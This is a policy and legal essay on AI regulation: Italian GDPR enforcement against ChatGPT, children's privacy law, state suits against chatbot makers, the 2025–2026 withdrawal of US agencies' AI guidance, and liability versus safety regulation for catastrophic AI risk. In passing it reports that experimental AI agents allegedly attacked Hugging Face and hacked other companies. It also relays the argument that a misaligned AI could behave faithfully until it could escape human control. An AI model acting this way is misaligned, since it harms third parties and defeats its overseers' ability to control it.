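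DeepSeek's chatbot stayed blocked longer than ChatGPT because the company would not answer the Garante's questions about privacy. The Garante did not have to find that DeepSeek's model was more dangerous.

The Garante continued its investigation of OpenAI after lifting the block. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT uses data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period.

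On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled both the fine and the campaign, without deciding whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR. The court based its ruling on the "one-stop shop" rule, under which a company that operates across Europe answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no European office when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, Ireland's authority recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base. According to PPC Land, the court held that the Italian authority should then have handed over the case, because it had not yet reached a final decision. Other national authorities had already transferred their files to Dublin.

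The annulled fine had been the only final GDPR decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. A developer that opens an office in Dublin can thus end a case that another country has spent a year preparing. This flaw comes from how the GDPR divides work among authorities, and it did not prevent Italy's emergency block in 2023.

### Children's data in the United States

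Congress had passed no equivalent of the GDPR when chatbots arrived, but it had passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. COPPA covers websites and online services aimed at children under 13, and other services whose operators actually know that a user is under 13. Before collecting a child's personal information, an operator must notify a parent and get verifiable consent. The operator must also let parents delete the information, and may keep it only as long as necessary.

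Such duties limit what companies can use for training. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, even after some parents had asked it to delete them. The FTC argued that the recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Amazon paid $25 million. In 2025 the FTC updated its COPPA rule for the first time since 2013. Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* describes the changes, including tighter limits on keeping children's data and sharing it with other companies. The FTC also said that a company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to others for training AI.

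COPPA gives the agency the civil penalties that Section 5 lacks, and they can be large. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million over claims that it had illegally collected data from children under 13, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. The case was not about AI, but the sum was far more than US agencies had collected in their AI cases.

The Act's weakness is its age limit. Many of the worst reports about chatbots involve teenagers, whom COPPA does not protect. It also does not regulate what a chatbot says to a child once a parent has agreed to the data collection.

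### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as friends or confidants. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to TeckNexus' *FTC Probe Targets AI Chatbot Companions*. The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

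In its orders, the FTC asked the companies how they design their characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, and use what people tell the chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children*. These are close to the questions a safety regulator would ask. But the FTC could only collect the answers, and would still need to bring a case under Section 5, COPPA or another statute to make a company change its product. The FTC quoted Chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that protecting children and fostering innovation were both priorities.

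Studies of this kind are slow. The FTC began one on social media and video streaming in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The first big change after the chatbot orders came from Character.AI, which was also facing lawsuits. In October 2025 the company said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. In March 2026 a letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) supported the study and urged the FTC to act against AI toy sellers that make unfair or deceptive claims.

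Online safety regulators abroad had more direct powers. Australia's eSafety Commissioner demanded information from four companion chatbot companies in October 2025. It also registered industry codes that require such services to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people, including children. The Online Safety Act was written to prevent this kind of harm, and Ofcom could examine the sharing of the images on X, but it said the Act did not let it investigate their creation in the separate Grok app.

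### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce state consumer laws, most of them modeled on Section 5. Many of these laws allow penalties for a first violation, which gave the states a stronger threat against companies than the FTC had. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The letter cited internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistant to flirt with children as young as eight.

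Kentucky sued Character.AI in early 2026 under consumer protection and privacy law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that 42 attorneys general served the company with a subpoena on June 12.

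Eight more states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14. They mainly accuse the company of deceiving parents and the public by saying ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide, violence and delusions. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its safeguards did not work as intended (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

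The states had reason to expect results, because in August 2026 Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. Character.AI was in bankruptcy by October. Forty attorneys general intervened in the case because a buyer might reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors or misuse its store of private conversations (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

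State legislatures were also writing rules for chatbots. California, New York and Connecticut had passed laws, and nearly 100 bills had been introduced by August 2026. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that the result may be a patchwork that burdens companies and does little for children. Ambrose prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards to age verification and bans.

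The suits against OpenAI went well beyond child protection. The eight states cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, and Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned. In September, Florida had asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

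Such orders would in effect use laws against misleading consumers to regulate frontier research in advance. They would let the states make OpenAI satisfy a court about the models themselves, which Italy's privacy order could not do. But consumer statutes contain no test for whether a model is aligned, so a judge would have to invent one or leave it to outside experts.

California's suit, filed in November 2026, is about loss of control itself. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. It is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance.

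## What happened when US agencies withdrew their AI guidance and rules?

By the time eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the federal agencies that had promised in 2023 to police automated systems had withdrawn much of what they had said about AI. The reversal began on January 20, 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This ended, among other things, a requirement that developers of the largest models report to the government. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a policy of American "AI dominance". Agencies had to review their actions under the Biden order and suspend any that conflicted with the new policy, as Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) recounts.

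Five withdrawals followed, and only the last one repealed part of a binding rule:

| Date | Agency | What it withdrew | Legal form | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | EEOC | Web pages on AI and hiring | Guidance | No change in employers' duties |
| May 12, 2025 | CFPB | 67 documents, including three circulars on algorithms | Guidance | No change in lenders' duties, but less risk of enforcement |
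| June 17, 2025 | SEC | Proposal on predictive data analytics | Proposed rule | None, because it had never bound anyone |
| December 22, 2025 | FTC | Order against Rytr | Settlement order | Rytr could again sell a review generator |
| July 21, 2026 | CFPB | The "effects test" in Regulation B | Binding rule | No disparate impact claims under the rule |

### The EEOC's web pages and charges

The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website on January 27, 2025, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts* reports that the agency explained that Trump had rescinded the Biden-era orders on AI and that it wanted to check the documents against his new order. The agency did not call the advice wrong. The pages were still missing when writers for the National Law Review tried the old addresses on March 21, 2026.

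The EEOC did not need a vote to remove its AI guidance from its website, and it could not have held one. Trump had just fired two Democratic commissioners, including Charlotte Burrows, who had led the agency and had called some AI hiring tools "snake oil". The dismissals left the commission without a quorum and unable to make some of its more important enforcement decisions (Foley & Lardner, 2025).

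Removing the guidance changed little by itself. Pauline Kim, a law professor who had testified to the EEOC about AI in 2023, told TechTarget that the documents had only explained how existing doctrine applied to algorithms. There also wasn't much AI enforcement to stop, since the EEOC had never taken major action against a hiring tool that had learned a bias.

A second presidential order, Executive Order 14281, did more by telling agencies on April 23, 2025 to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations that include disparate-impact liability. According to Carrier Management (2025), the order's rationale is that the doctrine encourages people to assume that any racial imbalance in a workforce comes from discrimination, which burdens businesses. An employer who fears that assumption also has a motive to hire by race, which Title VII forbids. Critics reply that the doctrine is most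 useful against algorithms. Software trained on past decisions can exclude a group without anyone intending it, and the unequal result may then be the only evidence.

The EEOC followed the order closely. In a September 2025 internal memo, it gave staff until the end of the month to close all pending charges based solely on disparate impact, with limited exceptions. The workers would get letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The law firm Seyfarth's survey *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) concludes that the agency cannot comply with the order and also pursue claims that a neutral-looking screening algorithm or coding test disproportionately excludes some groups.

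In October 2025, one claimant challenged the closures in *Cross v. EEOC*, alleging that the commission had exceeded its authority (Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*). The wording of Title VII gives the complaint some support, because the EEOC "shall" investigate a charge but only "may" sue over it.

The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Those guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule of thumb and describe how employers can show that a test with unequal results is related to the job. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

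### The CFPB's 67 documents

The CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, revoked 67 guidance documents in a single notice on May 12, 2025. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) calls this Vought's largest single revocation and adds that the agency had been asking courts to dismiss pending cases.

The list of withdrawn guidance in the Federal Register (2025) includes both circulars on explaining credit refusals, the 2022 one on complex algorithms and the 2023 one on the checklist of reasons. It also includes Circular 2024-06, which covered background dossiers and algorithmic scores used in hiring and promotion. Vought also withdrew a 2021 advisory opinion on matching people to records by name alone.

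The notice gives three reasons. The CFPB would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and made compliance less burdensome. The agency also had less need for guidance because it was reducing its enforcement to what the statutes required, in part because much of its work overlapped with that of the FTC, the Justice Department, bank regulators and the states. Finally, companies could not claim to rely on documents they knew were generally not binding. Vought called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and left open the possibility of reissuing some of the documents.

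The first reason has some merit, because an agency can use guidance to create duties without asking for public comment. The notice cites a 2023 opinion that treated certain fees as probably unlawful under a section that never mentions fees. But this reason applies poorly to the circulars on credit refusals, because Regulation B and its commentary already contained the circulars' main points.

The CFPB's second reason pointed to the states as a substitute, yet the 67 documents it withdrew included a 2022 interpretive rule on the states' authority to enforce the federal consumer finance statute. The states kept that authority, which comes from Congress, but the withdrawal removed the CFPB's own account of what they could do.

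Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in private lawsuits, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) published advice on how to do so. A judge may still find the reasoning persuasive, though a lender can now argue that the agency no longer supports it.

### A proposal and a settlement

The rule the SEC withdrew had never taken effect. In July 2023 the agency had proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to look for and neutralize conflicts of interest in their predictive software, such as an app that nudges customers toward trades that profit the firm. It dropped the proposal along with 13 others (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025). In *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said it did not intend to issue a final rule and would have to start again with a new proposal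 if it later wanted one. It did not criticize the 2023 proposal. The SEC kept the powers it had used against Delphia.

The FTC, by contrast, set aside a final order, issued in December 2024, that had banned Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr decision was the first action under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

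The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* first argues that the complaint against Rytr was legally insufficient. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations: it supplies deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it has reason to know that a buyer will use the product to break the law. The complaint alleged that some Rytr users generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but not that anyone published a false one or that Rytr knew of such use. The unfairness claim also failed because the complaint did not show a likely injury to consumers.

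Ferguson had made a similar argument in a 2024 dissent, writing that the theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters. The objection is respectable and predates the Action Plan, but the comparison is too generous to Rytr. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's tool can write thousands of detailed reviews of products that its user may never have used. Three commissioners had also found a violation of Section 5 on the same facts, and the law had not changed since. When the FTC dropped the order, it said it would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

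### The change to Regulation B

The CFPB took about eight months to change Regulation B. The agency proposed the change on November 13, 2025, took comments for 32 days, published the final rule on April 22, 2026, and put it into effect on July 21. A future director who wants to restore the old text will have to go through the same steps.

Since 1977, Regulation B had included a statement that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, modeled on the Supreme Court's employment cases. The test was a form of disparate impact, and lenders had much the same business-need defense that employers have under Title VII. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sets the old and new wording side by side. The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. Using a neutral factor now counts as discrimination only if the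 lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for race, sex or another protected trait, intending to help or harm people on that basis.

In the earlier example of a woman denied a credit card because of her occupation, the lender must still name her occupation in its notice, because the CFPB did not change that part of Regulation B. But if the model rejects far more women than men because of the jobs they hold, the CFPB no longer treats the disparity as a violation unless someone intended it. If the model learned this pattern from old loan records, perhaps no one intended the disparity.

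The rule also affects advertising. Regulation B used to cover acts and practices that discourage people from applying for credit, but now covers only statements, including images. NCLC expects more digital redlining, in which a lender shows its best offers online only to chosen groups. For-profit lenders may also no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programs, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

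ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026) describes the rule as carrying out Executive Order 14281. A president cannot amend a statute by order, so the CFPB had to base the change on a reading of the 1974 Act. It argued that the Act's wording covers only intentional discrimination, and that following that wording mattered more than the interests of anyone who had relied on the old rule.

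The argument from the wording is serious. Title VII bars practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Supreme Court relied on comparable language in the Fair Housing Act when it upheld disparate impact claims there in 2015. The credit statute has no such phrase. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. NCLC argues from history instead, noting that House and Senate committee reports endorsed the effects test for credit, federal agencies jointly accepted it in 1994, and Congress amended the Act repeatedly without rejecting it. Judges who give little weight to committee reports will probably find this argument less convincing.

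The CFPB received about 64,500 public comments on the rule, acknowledged that most opposed it, and adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, ran the comments through four large language models and found that 96% of the unique ones opposed ending disparate impact liability. This is evidence that the change was unpopular, but it has no bearing on what the 1974 Act means.

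The Alliance sued on May 27, 2026, along with the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test their models for bias. They argue that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB did an inadequate cost-benefit analysis and skipped a required small-business review, and that Vought had no lawful authority to run the agency. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case was pending. Under Judge Beryl Howell's schedule, the two sides file briefs until January 12, 2027.

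### What remained in force

None of the withdrawals repealed a statute. Congress wrote the burdens of proof for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a worker can still bring the kind of claim that the EEOC now closes.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important test of that right for AI. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that Workday's software repeatedly rejected him for jobs. In May 2025 the judge allowed his age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The judge did not rule on whether the software discriminates. The claim rests on disparate impact, a theory the EEOC largely abandoned four months later.

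Private lawsuits do not fully replace an agency, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision or how it treated other applicants. The iTutorGroup applicant discovered the age limit only by applying twice. An agency can demand the records of all applicants before anyone has proved a violation.

Borrowers are worse off than workers because the wording of the credit statute is less favorable to them. They can ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. They can also use the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other housing loans, but it does not help someone refused a credit card or an ordinary car loan. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overrule the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

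State law fills some of the gap. Every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, according to NCLC, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in a way that results in discrimination and required them to tell workers when they use it (Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination*).

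Court judgments also proved harder to undo than the agencies' own orders. In 2024 the CFPB settled a discrimination case against Townstone, a mortgage company, which agreed to pay a fine and obey civil rights law. Under Trump, the agency asked the court to reopen the judgment so it could return the fine. Judge Valderrama refused in June 2025, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025). The FTC didn't need a judge's permission to release Rytr from its order because the FTC had issued the order itself.

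### The same statutes under new officials

Between the agencies' 2023 statement and these reversals, the officials changed, but Congress did not rewrite Section 5, Title VII or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Trump put new people in charge of the EEOC, the CFPB and the FTC within weeks of taking office, and then dismissed commissioners who were likely to resist them.

In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The dismissals probably decided the Rytr case. By December 2025 the FTC had two members out of five, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). If Slaughter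 and Bedoya had stayed and voted as they had in 2024, the vote would have tied 2–2 and the consent order would have stood.

Slaughter sued and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone. He reasoned that the FTC exercises that power when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from such removal. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887.

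Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote, which would make it harder for a president to use a commission freely but also harder for the commission to do anything.

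Most of the withdrawals were complete before the ruling, so it cannot explain them. A 2020 decision had already made the CFPB's director removable at will. The ruling did end the prospect that courts would restore the old arrangement. Members of Europe's data protection authorities still have the kind of protection against removal that FTC commissioners have lost.

Funding cuts seem to have mattered less. The CFPB withdrew its guidance in May 2025, two months before Congress cut the ceiling on the agency's annual funding from the Federal Reserve by almost half. The lower ceiling will be more of an obstacle for any later director who wants to resume examining credit models.

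The agencies kept working. The EEOC regained its quorum in October 2025 when Brittany Panuccio, a Republican, joined the commission. An article on Mondaq predicted that the commission's new leaders would use the quorum to bring lawsuits, challenge diversity programs and pursue religious discrimination cases. All of that falls under Title VII, the statute the agency had earlier applied to hiring algorithms.

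A mandate therefore permits an agency to act but usually does not require it to. Roberts repeated an earlier statement that the executive may decide "how to prioritize and how aggressively to pursue legal actions". Congress can narrow that freedom by writing duties into a statute, which a court can then enforce, as it did when it required the EEOC to investigate charges. But Section 5 does not require the FTC to bring any cases about AI in a given year.

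This counts heavily against the strong version of the mandate gap explanation. If that version were right, agencies with full power over AI discrimination would have kept using that power. The EEOC and the CFPB had it in 2023 and still had most of it in 2026. The weak version, in which a mandate is one condition among several, fits much better. It can also account for the FTC, which lost interest in one use of Section 5 but kept suing companies that lied about their AI.

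## Why does enforcement after harm suit discrimination and fraud but not catastrophe?

The EEOC and the CFPB pulled back from policing AI discrimination, even though enforcement after harm suits that problem fairly well. A regulator can catch a lender whose model rejected too many women, make it compensate them, and order it to change the model. No regulator could do the same after an engineered epidemic. The economist Steven Shavell gave the general reason in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

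### Shavell's four factors

Shavell compared two ways of controlling accidents. Under liability, people choose their own precautions but pay for any harm they cause, and the prospect of paying makes them careful. Under safety regulation, the government tells them in advance what to do. Shavell had private lawsuits in mind, but an agency's fines and refund orders also follow a violation and also work by deterrence, so most of the reasoning applies to them too. The better choice depends on four factors:

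- whether the company or the government knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether anyone would sue it
- how much each system costs to run

Liability works better when the company knows more than the regulator, because the company then chooses the precautions. It is also usually cheaper, since courts deal only with accidents that happen, while safety inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones. Regulation works better when a company could go bankrupt or never be sued, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for all the harm it causes will spend too little on safety.

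Most of these factors favor liability for a bank's biased lending model. The bank can find out how its model works more easily than the CFPB can, and thousands of past decisions are evidence of how it treats women. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 10,000 people, who each lose $2,000 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. A large bank can easily pay the $20 million total. A regulator that checked every credit model before use would spend most of its effort on models that harm nobody. Rejected applicants rarely know they have a case, which weakens liability, but bank examiners and the notice of reasons partly make up for this. Liability works even better for fraud, because customers know what they paid and anyone can read the advertisement.

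Suppose a frontier model helps someone make a pathogen that kills millions of people. The developer knows far more about its own model than any official does, which counts in favor of liability. But that advantage is smaller than it looks. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro 2026). The government also probably knows more than any AI company about who is trying to make biological weapons, because much of that information is secret.

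If an AI model helped someone release a pathogen that killed millions, the developer could not pay for the deaths. It might not even be sued, because survivors would have to trace the outbreak to a particular model and then persuade a court to blame the developer as well as the person who released the pathogen. After a severe loss of control, there might be no working court. Liability usually costs less than inspection, but that advantage shrinks here because inspecting the few companies that build frontier models is much cheaper than inspecting thousands of lenders. When four advocacy groups sued the frontier developers in November 2026, they named only five companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

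In a 1983 working paper version of the article, Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control the typical tort, while the government should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) shows that regulation falls short because officials lack perfect information, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Using them together is generally better than using either alone.

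### What a developer stands to lose

Some round numbers show how much the inability to pay matters. They are illustrative, not estimates.

| | Biased lending model | Catastrophic release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Size of the harm | $20 million | $10 trillion |
| Company's worth | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Society's expected loss | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Company's expected liability, at most | $2 million | $0.5 billion |
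| Value to society of halving the risk | $1 million | $5 billion |
| Value to the company of halving the risk, at most | $1 million | $0.25 billion |

The bank can pay for all the harm, so a precaution is worth as much to the bank as to society. The developer can lose no more than the $500 billion it is worth. Its expected liability is therefore 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is 5% of society's expected loss. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would spare society $5 billion in expected losses, but a developer that counts only its legal exposure would save $0.25 billion and end up $0.75 billion worse off.

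The developer in this example bears 5% of the expected loss whatever the odds of catastrophe, because the 5% is the company's worth divided by the size of the harm. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Many people would call even 0.1% too high.

The true share would probably be lower, because the calculation assumes that someone sues, wins and collects everything the company has. If the catastrophe would ruin the company anyway, the threat of a lawsuit adds no further deterrent. Developers' executives and staff do have other reasons to be careful, since they don't want to die in an epidemic and they care about their reputations and future profits. But these motives don't come from the law, and competition can weaken them.

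### Injuries that have not happened yet

A person who wanted to stop a dangerous release in advance would have trouble getting into federal court. Standing, the right to bring a case, requires an injury that is actual or imminent. The Supreme Court applied this strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not sent out their files and the risk of future harm was not enough.

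The Court did say that a person may seek an injunction against a future harm if the risk is imminent and substantial. Someone who fears that next year's model will help a terrorist would find it hard to prove that the risk meets that test. In a 2013 case about surveillance, the Court also held that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a harm that is not certainly impending. Under that rule, a hospital that stockpiled masks out of the same fear could not sue over the cost.

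State courts set their own rules, which may be why the advocacy groups filed their November suit in San Francisco Superior Court. California's unfair competition law still requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, though the state's attorney general does not have to.

Agencies do not need standing, but the wording of their statutes can limit them in much the same way. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes injury or is likely to. In 2016 the agency ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software, although nobody had shown that any patient suffered identity theft. The FTC reasoned that a low chance of a large injury could be enough. A federal appeals court suspended the order that year, writing that "likely" does not include something with a low likelihood. It threw out the order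 in 2018 on a different ground, so the point is not settled. If the court's reading holds, a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an epidemic would not make a practice unfair, however many people the epidemic would kill.

Safety agencies face a similar hurdle because of a 1980 Supreme Court ruling on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had good evidence of harm at much higher exposures but little at 10 parts per million. It reasoned that since nobody knew of a safe level, the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Court struck the rule down. In the main opinion, Justice Stevens wrote that the agency first had to show that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit.

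Stevens wrote that if drinking chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk would clearly be insignificant. He added that if regularly breathing gasoline vapor carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. The illustrative AI release has the same odds as the gasoline vapor. But Stevens was describing the risk to each exposed person, which scientists can estimate from studies of workers and animals. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

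The ruling let the agency make cautious assumptions and did not demand scientific certainty. The agency prepared its risk estimates and issued the same limit again in 1987. The requirement of proof therefore kept the old limit in place for seven years, a delay that is tolerable for some risks but very harmful for others.

The benzene ruling interpreted one workplace safety law, and Congress can write a statute that requires less proof. Four years earlier, a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline under the Clean Air Act. The court reasoned that a law against emissions that "will endanger" health lets the government act before proving actual harm.

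### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks lawsuits could do much more if the law changed. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* summarizes Weil's criticism that under current US law, an injured person must prove negligence and punitive damages are rarely available. Weil (2026) repeated the criticism after the year's incidents in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

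Weil would address the negligence problem with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, and *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that frontier AI development is dangerous in much the same sense. Negligence may not be as hard to prove as Weil fears. In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, another law professor, says courts need not always look inside an AI system. For example, a judge can infer fault simply from a self-driving car running a red light.

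Strict liability does not help when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the damage it did. It would have to pay before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or stop the courts from working.

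In the example, the developer would not pay for $9.5 billion of the $10 billion expected loss. If the same release had a 10% chance of causing a near miss, a court could restore the incentive by charging the developer $95 billion for one. If the chance were only 1%, the charge would have to be $950 billion, which is more than the company is worth. Charging for near misses works in this example only if a near miss is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe.

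In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Weil also points out in Noema that a misaligned AI system that understood its situation could hide the danger by serving its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Biological weapons pose a similar difficulty, because a model could help with many harmless questions and then contribute to one successful attack.

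The Supreme Court is a more immediate obstacle, because it said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. For a near miss that did $100 million in damage, nine times the compensation is $900 million, less than 1% of the $95 billion charge. The Court has sometimes considered likely harm as well as actual harm, but a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe is not likely in the ordinary sense.

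Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities (Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*). An insurer that might have to pay billions of dollars would want to inspect the model before covering it and charge more for a risky one, so a private company would be doing a kind of regulation before any harm occurred.

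Insurance large enough to cover a catastrophe may not exist. As Anthropic prepared to go public in October 2026, it told investors that there might be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups cites an amended filing in which the company doubted that even the entire insurance industry could cover one. Anthropic's insurance had not even paid for all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Compulsory insurance could still make developers more careful about harms of a few billion dollars, and it would show the public how insurers judge the odds.

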